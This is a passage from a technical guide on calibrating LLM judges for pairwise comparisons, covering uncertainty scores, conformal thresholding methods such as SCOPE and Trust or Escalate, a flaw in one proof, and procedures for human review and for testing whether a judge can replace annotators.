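- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the judge for a number, for example between 0 and 1.
- Token probability: the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gave to the letter of its verdict.
- Agreement between orders: the evaluator checks whether the verdict survives a swap.
- Agreement among simulated annotators: the judge answers several times, each time after reading a different handful of example human preferences.

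*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared these signals with its own, the two-order entropy score. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones on 2,000 MT-Bench pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.484 |
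| Token probability | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.741 |
| Agreement between orders | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.594 | 0.600 | not tested | not tested |
| Two-order entropy | 0.685 | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

Stated confidence was useless for all four judges, and newer models don't necessarily do better. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict rolls of weighted dice from descriptions of them. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

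Stated confidence did roughly as well as token probability in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected human preferences on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies from three kinds of conversation. Under the same limit on errors, they could accept 75%, 39% and 45% of pairs using stated confidence, and 82%, 35% and 46% using token probability. An evaluator whose judge returns only text can therefore try stated confidence, but should check it against labels first.

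Token probability usually overstates a judge's accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, confidence and accuracy differed by 24 points on average. That alone does little harm, because the evaluator can use the calibration set to choose whatever threshold works, even 0.999. It is worse if the probabilities rank the verdicts poorly, because no threshold can correct that. Agreement between orders is also limited, because it has only two values. If the order-consistent verdicts are wrong 15% of the time, it gives the evaluator no way to pick out a safer subset.

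Studies disagree on whether simulated annotators beat token probability. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced simulated annotators and found that they did. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, their AUROC was 0.723, against 0.642 for token probability. Badshah and colleagues found the reverse, but they used a different version of the method. Jung and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over five simulated annotators, whereas Badshah and colleagues counted the five votes, which allows only three levels of confidence (3, 4 or 5 votes out of 5). The table therefore probably understates how well the original method performs.

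Much of the benefit may also have little to do with simulating people. When Jung and colleagues gave the example preferences random labels, AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, so most of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts. The real labels mattered more on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, where AUROC was 0.731 for token probability, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones.

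Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for these methods. Badshah and colleagues sampled five answers per question from each of two judges on three benchmarks. In five of the six combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement among the five answers was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

### The two-order entropy score

Badshah and colleagues call their score bidirectional preference entropy. The evaluator asks about the pair in both orders and reads off the probability that the judge prefers response A each time, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The score is the entropy of the average:

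$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right].$$

A wins if the average $\bar p$ is above 0.5, and the same averaging can serve as a tie rule. The score is 0 when the judge is certain of the same response in both orders, and it is highest, at 0.693, when $\bar p$ is 0.5.

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.10 when A comes second. The average is 0.525 and the entropy is 0.692, so the evaluator abstains, even though each call looked confident on its own. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.91, the average is 0.93 and the entropy is about 0.25, so the evaluator accepts the verdict under most thresholds.

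Taking the entropy only changes the scale. Entropy falls steadily as $\bar p$ moves away from 0.5, so accepting scores below 0.25 is the same as accepting pairs on which one response's average probability is above about 0.93. Any advantage over token probability must come from judging each pair in the second order as well. Over the 12 combinations of four judges and three benchmarks, the AUROC gain ranged from 0.001 to 0.073, with a median of 0.02. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, the two-order score did slightly worse than token probability on two of the three benchmarks.

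Cheng and colleagues tested the same score on their dialogues. Adding the second order raised the share of pairs they could accept by 0.2 to 3.2 points. It raised accuracy by just under a point on two of the datasets and lowered it by 1.9 points on the third. So the second call doubles the cost and usually brings a modest improvement. It is more useful for judges with a strong order effect, and an evaluator who already runs both orders needs no extra calls.

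The score needs token probabilities, which many commercial judges do not provide, and the judge must be prompted to give its verdict without an explanation so that the verdict is the first word of the output. The score is nearly the same for a judge that is unsure in both orders (0.52 and 0.53) and one that confidently reverses its verdict when the order changes (0.95 and 0.10). The evaluator abstains in both cases, but should keep both probabilities, because the first pattern suggests a close pair and the second suggests position bias.

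### How SCOPE sets the threshold

The procedure works with any uncertainty score:

1. Collect human-labelled comparisons of the same kind as the ones to be judged, and compute the judge's verdict and score for each.
2. For every possible threshold, count the verdicts it would accept, $m$, and how many of those are wrong, $w$.
3. With a target error rate of $\alpha$, keep the thresholds for which $w \le \alpha m - 1$.
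4. Use the largest of these, which accepts the most verdicts. If there are none, abstain on everything.

To see where the rule comes from, let $S$ be 1 for an accepted verdict and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 for a wrong verdict. The aim is an expected number of accepted errors no larger than $\alpha$ times the expected number of accepted verdicts, or

$$\mathbb{E}[S(E - \alpha)] \le 0.$$

Each accepted verdict adds $-\alpha$ to this total if it is right and $1 - \alpha$ if it is wrong. The next comparison, whose label is unknown, can add at most $1 - \alpha$, which is less than 1. If the calibration comparisons add up to $-1$ or less, the total therefore stays below zero even if the next verdict is accepted and wrong. Since the calibration total is $w - \alpha m$, the requirement is $w \le \alpha m - 1$. Badshah and colleagues adapted this argument from *LEC* (2025), which also applies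 it to systems that route questions between two models.

At a 10% error target, 100 accepted calibration verdicts may include at most 9 errors, and 50 may include at most 4. At least 10 accepted verdicts are needed to pass, and if there are exactly 10, all must be correct. At a 5% target, the minimum is 20.

The largest threshold that passes can be larger than one that fails. For example, if the 100 most certain verdicts contain 10 errors and the 200 most certain contain 18, the threshold at 100 fails and the one at 200 passes, because the limit for 200 verdicts is 19 errors.

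### Error rates and coverage

Badshah and colleagues split each benchmark in half 1,000 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. With a 10% target, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Coverage varied much more:

| Judge | MT-Bench: error on all pairs | coverage | RewardBench: error on all pairs | coverage | Arena: error on all pairs | coverage |
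|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

On MT-Bench, the two smallest judges had similar error rates, but the 14B model's coverage was twice as high because its score ranked the verdicts better. Coverage also falls quickly at lower error targets. For Llama on MT-Bench, it was 79.0% at a 15% target, 54.3% at 10% and 7.2% at 5%. On JudgeBench, where the small judges are barely better than chance, at a 10% target the 7B model could keep 2.3% of its verdicts and the 14B model could keep 11.4%.

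Simpler rules missed the 10% target. Accepting every verdict with a token probability above 90% kept the error rate under 10% in only one of the 12 combinations, and the worst had an error rate of 25.1%. Choosing the threshold that gave a 10% error rate on the calibration data, with no safety margin, led to test error rates of 10.1% to 12.4%.

SCOPE also had up to 2.4 times the coverage of that second rule. The extra coverage came from its better score, as the simpler rules used token probabilities from a single order. The threshold formula cannot explain the gain, because with the same scores, SCOPE's requirement that $w \le \alpha m - 1$ is stricter than $w \le \alpha m$ and can never accept more.

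Calibration needs fairly few labels, but coverage depends heavily on their accuracy. Llama's coverage on MT-Bench was 36% with 50 calibration labels, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama's coverage fell from 55% to 15%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 2%. The flipped labels look like errors by the judge and use up the error allowance. Real votes also contain atypical choices, so collecting several votes on each calibration pair may raise coverage more than collecting more pairs.

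### A gap in the proof

A simple case contradicts Badshah and colleagues' claim that the bound holds however good or bad the judge is, provided the calibration comparisons and the new ones come from the same source. If a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its uncertainty score is unrelated to its errors, there is a 20% chance ($0.85^{10}$) that its ten most certain calibration verdicts are all correct. The rule then finds a passing threshold, but every set of new verdicts it accepts has an expected error rate of 15%, above the promised 10%.

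The proof wrongly treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons even after the evaluator has chosen the threshold. The evaluator chose that threshold because it performed well on the calibration comparisons, without using the new one. This doesn't matter for losses that can only fall as the abstention threshold rises, but the error rate among accepted verdicts can rise or fall.

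Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a bound for a closely related rule. The error rate among accepted predictions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration labels and $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one comparison is left out. With 1,000 labels and an average $K$ of 10, a 10% target becomes a bound of 11.8%. The evaluator can estimate $K$ by resampling the calibration set. It is usually small when the score ranks verdicts well and can be large when it does not. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares other repairs, including changing the loss so that it can only fall.

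The experiments suggest that the extra term was small for judges with informative scores, but they would not reliably reveal a failure with a bad score. Some reported results show zero coverage with zero error, so test splits in which the rule accepted nothing were evidently counted as having no error. In the example above, the rule would accept nothing in most splits, and the average error would look safe.

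A simple safeguard is to choose the threshold on half of the labels and count errors on the other half. Because the second half had no influence on the threshold, an ordinary binomial calculation can bound the error rate. If 100 verdicts in the second half pass the threshold and at most 5 are wrong, the evaluator can be 90% confident that the true error rate among passing verdicts is below 10%.

### A stricter guarantee and a cascade of judges

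*Trust or Escalate* uses that kind of calculation to choose the threshold. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold and loosen it in steps. At each one they compute an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the errors so far, and they stop before the bound exceeds the target. The error rate then stays within the target with a chosen probability, 90% in their experiments, for the particular calibration set the evaluator has.

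| Accepted calibration verdicts | Errors allowed by SCOPE (10% target) | Errors allowed by *Trust or Escalate* (10% target, 90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

SCOPE aims to keep the error rate within the target only on average over possible calibration sets, so an evaluator with one calibration set may well exceed it. For Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which implies that a large share of the splits exceeded the 10% target. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of a margin on TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement with humans. A threshold fitted to GPT-4-turbo's calibration errors without a margin met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 splits. Their method, which adds a margin, met it in 90.8%, with coverage of 55.7% rather than 57.7%.

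The method also saves money by escalating through three judges, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The evaluator calibrates the cheapest judge first, then calibrates each later judge using only the pairs that the earlier ones declined. Each judge is allowed a 3.3% chance of missing the target error rate, so the chance that any of the three misses it is at most the permitted 10%. If all three meet the target, so does the whole cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs.

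On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human vote on 77.8% of pairs when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of those. With a target of 80%, a cheaper version accepted 77.6% of pairs at 21.5% of GPT-4-turbo's cost. A version without GPT-4-turbo accepted 68.3% at 12.6% of the cost.

Those savings come from using a single simulated annotator. At the 85% target, the cascade with one simulated annotator cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per pair, and with five it cost 2.8 times as much. The extra four raised coverage by only 2.3 points.

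All three models have since been superseded, so these prices and agreement rates are out of date. The procedure can still be used with any judges, and letting a cheap model settle the clear cases is still a good idea. Badshah and colleagues reported that SCOPE accepts up to 3.2 times as many verdicts on MT-Bench as *Trust or Escalate*, but their comparison used the three-level vote count and a single judge, so it is weak evidence about the original cascade.

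The method accepts more judgements when errors fall steadily as confidence rises, because a run of confident mistakes stops the search early. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when the judge picks the best of many responses instead of the better of two. For GPT-OSS-120B on Chatbot Arena, the share of threshold pairs whose agreement rates were in the wrong order rose from 12% with five candidates to 33% with 20. A random order would give 50%. To avoid the problem, they first cut the candidates to a shortlist.

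### Where to send the remaining pairs

An uncertain pair can go to a larger judge, or the same judge can be given more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge first marks a factual answer from memory. If it is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, a person decides. With a 20% error target, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of one trivia dataset without searching. Searching may help when the judge lacks a fact, but it is unlikely to settle which of two poems is better.

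This design has two thresholds, and the evaluator tries many combinations to find the one with the highest coverage. The confidence bound is valid for one combination fixed in advance, but when the evaluator tries thousands and keeps the best, it is likely to be one that looks good by chance. The paper therefore also reports a version that divides the permitted failure probability by the number of combinations.

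An evaluator can also use a panel of judges, but the judges may share errors, and the evaluator must calibrate the panel's final vote, not just each judge. Cheng and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of three different models, so that each model alone met a 10% limit on errors, and then took a majority vote. The vote exceeded the limit on all three datasets, with error rates of 11.8%, 13.9% and 15.4%. Their solution multiplies all three thresholds by the same number, which preserves their ratios, and chooses that number by counting the errors of the final vote. Setting the ratios and the multiplier on separate sets of labels would be safer, for the same reason as in the proof above.

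People tend to disagree more about the pairs that are escalated to human review. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. The majority had 90% of the votes on pairs the cascade had accepted and 82% on pairs it had declined. This gap suggests that the uncertainty score tracks human disagreement, but it also means that a single reviewer's answer is less conclusive on the pairs that need review.

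Lail therefore tries to separate uncertainty caused by human disagreement from uncertainty caused by the judge's lack of knowledge, since more labels reduce only the second kind. Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of language-inference questions with 100 human labels each. Sending experts the 10% of items with the highest estimated uncertainty of the second kind removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15.0, and this approach needs no model.

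### When new comparisons differ from the calibration set

All of these bounds assume that the new comparisons resemble the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They calibrated on one benchmark and judged another, again with a 10% target. Thresholds from RewardBench, where most pairs are easy, led to error rates of 15% to 20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. For Qwen2.5 32B, the threshold accepted verdicts on 98% of Arena pairs, and 20.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In the other direction, the thresholds were stricter than necessary, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%.

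Even moving thresholds between similar benchmarks led to small violations of the error target. Thresholds from Chatbot Arena produced error rates of 9.9% to 12.2% on MT-Bench, above the target for three of the four judges.

New systems may be less of a problem than new questions. Jung and colleagues divided their Arena data so that no system appeared in both the calibration and test sets. Coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, about eight points lower than in the main experiment, but the cascade still met the target in 91% of splits. However, the systems in that test came from about the same period and answered the same kind of question. A new system that writes in a style the judge overrates would be a harder case, because the judge would make its errors with high confidence. An evaluator who adds a system to a leaderboard should label some of its accepted pairs and recalibrate if the error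 rate has changed.

### What the percentage refers to

A bound on the overall error rate does not guarantee the same bound for each kind of question. Suppose 80% of the accepted verdicts concern writing and 20% concern mathematics. If 5% of the writing verdicts and 30% of the mathematics verdicts are wrong, the overall error rate is 10%, so the evaluation meets a 10% target despite the much higher error rate in mathematics. Each kind of question that matters therefore needs its own threshold and enough labels to set it.

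Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the error rate. Cheng and colleagues divide the accepted errors by all pairs, including those on which the judge abstained. On MSC, a set of social conversations, a single judge using token probability accepted 34.6% of pairs, and its accepted errors made up 10.3% of all pairs, so about 30% of its accepted verdicts were wrong. Their limit has a simpler proof because abstaining more can only reduce the rate they measure, but a reader could wrongly take "10% risk" to mean that nine in ten accepted verdicts are right.

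Badshah and colleagues removed every pair that people had called a tie, and Jung and colleagues did the same when comparing uncertainty signals. Ties still occur in real use, and a judge that cannot declare one will name a winner for some of them. In a set of 1,000 pairs, people might call 200 ties. If the evaluator accepts verdicts on half of the other 800 with a 10% error rate, and also accepts verdicts on 40 of the ties, then 80 of the 440 accepted verdicts, or 18%, disagree with people.

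Jung and colleagues did run one test with ties, on the Auto-J benchmark. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on only 63.2% of pairs, which they suggest may be due to the tie label. Their cascade still met an 80% agreement target in 90% of splits, but it covered only 42.6% of the pairs. An evaluator who expects ties should keep them in the calibration set, count a named winner on a tied pair as an error, and accept the lower coverage.

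### Why a win rate on accepted pairs can mislead

Even a judge that makes no errors on accepted pairs can rank the wrong system first. Suppose people prefer system X's response on 400 of 1,000 prompts and system Y's on the other 600. X's wins are mostly obvious, such as code that runs when Y's does not, while Y's are mostly subtle. The judge's confidence is high enough to accept 300 of X's wins and 200 of Y's. X therefore wins 60% of the accepted pairs, although its true win rate is 40%. Dropping pairs whose verdict changes with response order distorts the margin in the same way, but here the distortion is large enough to reverse the result.

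The accepted verdicts alone place X's win rate anywhere between 30% and 80%, depending on the other 500 pairs. The evaluator does not have to label all of those. With a random sample of 100, people would prefer X on about 20, and the estimate becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.40.$$

The sample's standard error is 4 points, which adds 2 points of uncertainty to the overall win rate because the abstained pairs are half of the total. The sample must be random, because the estimate is biased again if reviewers choose the most interesting disputes.

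Errors among the accepted verdicts can also favour one side. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from medical testing. They apply it to answers marked right or wrong, but it works equally well for two systems. Let $\hat p$ be the share of accepted verdicts for X, $q_X$ the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer X, and $q_Y$ its accuracy where they prefer Y. The corrected win rate is

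$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_Y - 1}{q_X + q_Y - 1}.$$

If the judge picks X in 60% of accepted verdicts, and its accuracy is 96% when X is better and 84% when the other system is better, X's corrected win rate is 0.44/0.80, or 55%. The overall error rate is 9.4%, so the evaluation meets a 10% target but still overstates X's win rate by five points. Both accuracies have to be measured on accepted pairs from these systems or very similar ones, because a judge that favours X's style will make different errors when other systems are competing.

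## Human review of disputed comparisons

Human reviewers decide the pairs that an LLM judge cannot settle, but they also misread responses and disagree with one another. A review procedure should catch their mistakes without forcing a winner on pairs where people's preferences really differ.

### A review procedure

1. Send reviewers the pairs on which the judge abstained, mixed with a random sample of the pairs on which the evaluator accepted its verdict.
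2. Show each reviewer the user's request, the two responses in random order, the written criteria and any material needed to check facts. Hide the systems' names, the judge's verdict and whether the pair was in dispute.
3. Have three people label each pair independently as A, B or "no clear preference". They also give their confidence and a one-sentence reason, and they can decline pairs outside their expertise.
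4. If all three give the same label, treat it as final.
5. If they disagree about something checkable, such as whether the code runs, have an adjudicator check it and decide the pair.
6. If they disagree about what matters more in a response, ask two further reviewers. Record a winner if at least four of the five chose it, and otherwise record "no clear preference". Keep all five labels.

The numbers three, five and four are reasonable defaults, not established standards. The table shows how often these rules give each result, depending on the share of the wider population that prefers A. It assumes that nothing checkable favours either response and that every reviewer picks A or B.

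| People who prefer A | A wins | No clear preference | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| 60% | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 80% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 95% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Even when people are evenly divided, the rules produce a winner 44% of the time, because a small group often agrees by chance. Looser rules produce one even more often. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng et al., 2026) requires at least three experts and 60% agreement. If that means 60% of the votes, three experts choosing between two items will always reach it, because even a 2–1 vote is 67%.

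The "no clear preference" option matters most when both responses are acceptable. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran a pilot in which annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more reasonable. The annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise, so they instead asked whether each reply was reasonable.

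Reviewers also need practice before their labels count. In *Judge's Verdict*, a study of LLM judges that grade answers, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave annotators worked examples and a pilot of 350 tasks. Annotators had to reach 80% accuracy before they could start on the real data.

### Keeping reviewers independent

Seeing a judge's reasons can change a reviewer's mind. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement on pairs where they had disagreed with it. People called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their first choice, while others may have deferred to a fluent explanation. Either way, the revised label is no longer independent evidence about whether the judge was right.

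Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, hid the judge's labels from their annotators, which kept the labels from influencing them. To measure that influence, an evaluator could instead show the verdict to a random half of the reviewers and compare how often each half agrees with the judge. If the judge's reasons might be useful, for instance because they point to a bug, reviewers can read them after submitting a first label. The evaluator should then keep both the first label and any revised one.

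Discussion between reviewers has a similar drawback, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested the result by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

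| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The two agreement rates come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the nine-point rise could be chance. Discussion may still be useful for finding out why reviewers disagree, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it makes their labels more reliable.

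### Missing knowledge and real disagreement

A comparison may be disputed because the judge lacks the ability or information to decide it, in which case an expert, a reference answer or a working copy of the code can resolve the dispute. It may also be disputed because competent people disagree, and then more labels will only measure the split more precisely.

Human disputes have the same two causes. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to classify the disagreements:

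- One researcher had misread the proposal (17%), both found its text confusing (6%), or one did not know of relevant earlier work (9%).
- It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question that had prompted them (5%).
- The researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23%).
- They weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%).
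- The remaining 19% had other causes.

An adjudicator can correct a reviewer's misreading or point out earlier work. But if the reviewer simply values novelty more than the adjudicator does and is overruled, the final label reflects only the adjudicator's taste.

Lail offers a way to estimate how much of a judge's uncertainty comes from each cause. The judge predicts how a pool of people would divide their votes, instead of giving one verdict. A statistical model treats this prediction as if it were worth $\lambda$ human labels and combines it with the labels the evaluator already has. If the judge predicts that a share $q_A$ of people will prefer A, and $c_A$ of the $n$ existing labels are for A, the estimated share is

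$$\hat p_A = \frac{\lambda q_A + c_A}{\lambda + n}.$$

The model learns $\lambda$, its trust in the judge, from items that people have already labelled. The uncertainty about the estimated share has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{\lambda + n + 1}}.$$

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two pairs and $\lambda$ is 5. People haven't labelled the first pair, and they have split 5–5 on the second. The estimate is 50% for both, so a method that uses only the predicted split would treat them as equally uncertain. But the estimate's standard deviation is 20 percentage points for the first pair and 12.5 for the second. One more label on the first pair reduces the expected squared error about seven times as much as one more on the second, where people probably do disagree.

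Lail's own ranking uses a related measure, the amount of information one more label would provide. On ChaosNLI, this ranking did better than ranking by total uncertainty, as reported in the previous section. Its lead grew when more items went to experts and disappeared when fewer did.

However, the ChaosNLI experiment tested only half of the method. The model gave every prediction about the same weight, equivalent to roughly five labels, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how many labels each item already had. Choosing the items with the fewest labels therefore worked about as well. On a new batch of disputed pairs with no labels, the method would have little basis for ranking them unless $\lambda$ varied from pair to pair. Labelling the least-labelled pairs first is a sensible rule until someone tests the method on data where the judge is much more reliable on some subjects than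 others.

### Judge accuracy and human agreement

LLM judges do worse on items that divide people. Subasic and colleagues built UPHELD, a dataset in which five annotators compared a chatbot's reply with a professional writer's reply in the same conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The table shows how often LLM judges matched the annotators' most common answer on a five-point scale or a yes-or-no question.

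| Annotators who gave the most common answer | Judge on five-point scale | Judge on yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

The top row is weak evidence about the judges, because an answer that only two of five people chose is a poor standard of correctness. The bottom row is more informative because all five people agreed, and the judge still gave a different answer on 37% of items on the five-point scale and 7% on the yes-or-no question. Disagreement among the people can't explain those errors, although some on the five-point scale may be only one point off.

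Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in a study of how AI agents handle conflicting evidence. Three people reviewed 50 excerpts to decide whether the agent had noticed a conflict, and 50 final answers to decide whether it had admitted uncertainty. On average, two reviewers agreed on 76.0% of the excerpts and 85.3% of the answers. GPT-5, the judge, matched the reviewers' majority decision on 70.0% of the excerpts and 72.0% of the answers.

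The judge, GPT-5, sometimes disagreed with the reviewers even when they were unanimous. With three reviewers and two possible labels, an average agreement of 85.3% means that all three agreed on 39 of the 50 answers and split on the other 11. GPT-5 contradicted the majority on 14 answers, so it contradicted all three reviewers on at least three.

The study also provides weak evidence that the judges share errors, since they seem to agree with one another more than with people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 gave the same label 86% to 93% of the time on these two questions, but that figure comes from the full dataset, where the behaviours were rare and judges could agree often by saying "no". Corrected for chance, agreement between judges was 0.41 to 0.64, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 between GPT-5 and the human majority. The difference is much smaller on this measure, and the two samples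 are not the same.

### When a majority label hides a split

A majority label discards the size of the majority, which can greatly exaggerate one system's lead. Suppose system X always gives detailed answers and system Y always gives short ones. If 60% of readers prefer the detailed answer on each prompt, a large group of reviewers will choose X by majority every time, giving X a 100% win rate. Averaging the individual labels gives 60%, which describes readers' preferences much better.

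The individual labels can also show why reviewers disagree. If the same reviewers favour detail on pair after pair, the reviewers probably fall into two groups with different tastes. If the minority changes from pair to pair, the responses are more likely to be close in quality. The evaluator can check this only by recording which reviewer gave each label.

When human annotators fall into two groups that disagree, a judge that agrees with the majority may serve only the larger group. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *AltRA-Test*, while developing a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If an evaluator cares about both groups, for example doctors and patients reading medical advice, they should collect enough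 labels from each to report separate results.

### Auditing accepted verdicts

Reviewing only disputed pairs will miss every error that the judge makes with confidence. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. About one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's panel of nine were wrong.

Suppose the evaluator accepts the judge's verdicts on 800 of 1,000 pairs and sends the 200 disputed pairs to human reviewers. The judge is wrong on 72 of the accepted pairs and would have been wrong on 80 of the disputed ones. If people review only the disputed pairs, nearly half of the judge's errors stay in the results. If they also review a random sample of 100 accepted pairs, they would find about nine errors, an estimated error rate of 9% with a standard error of about 3 points.

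The 300 reviewed pairs are not representative of the full 1,000. The judge was wrong on 89 of them, or 30%, while its error rate over all the pairs is 15%. To correct for this, the evaluator must count each disputed pair once and each audited pair eight times, because each audited pair represents eight accepted pairs. The same weights apply when the evaluator calculates a win rate from the human labels.

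The audit should record which system each error favoured. If eight of nine errors favour the same system, the judge probably has a bias that needs correcting.

Every audited pair should also get the same number of reviewers. If a second reviewer checks only the pairs where the first reviewer disagreed with the judge, the second review will remove some apparent judge errors but never find verdicts that the first reviewer wrongly confirmed, so the measured error rate will be too low.

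### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

Simple agreement with a majority label does not show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, because individual people also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with each reviewer in turn:

1. Have at least three people label 50 to 100 items, and run the judge on the same items.
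2. Leave out one reviewer, $j$. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining reviewers who agree with the judge and the share who agree with reviewer $j$.
3. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of items on which the judge does at least as well as the reviewer, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which the reviewer does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they are level count towards both.
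4. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the reviewers were experts and 0.1 when they were crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every reviewer and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Suppose the judge does better than a reviewer on 15 of 100 pairs, worse on 25 and equally well on 60. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.75 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge only has to beat 0.65, which it does, but the result just misses statistical significance ($p$ is about 0.06). With 200 pairs and the same proportions, $p$ falls to about 0.01 and the judge would probably win. A judge can therefore pass despite being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, or fail because there are too few labels.

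None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried on MT-Bench pairs passed the test. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of pairs, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (66%), but it did not win against any expert. Most pairs had only two expert labels, so leaving one expert out left only one other to compare with. This shortage of labels may partly explain why the models failed, and all six are now old.

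That test needs the same people to label every item, which is rarely possible with crowdworkers. Omar and colleagues removed the requirement. Their test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. If $R_h$ is Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and $R_m$ is alpha for the mixed panel, the judge passes when

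$$(R_m - R_h) + 0.1(1 - R_h)$$

is above zero in at least 95% of the resamples. With a human alpha of 0.6, for example, replacing one person may lower alpha to no less than 0.56.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had known correct answers, which let the researchers check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

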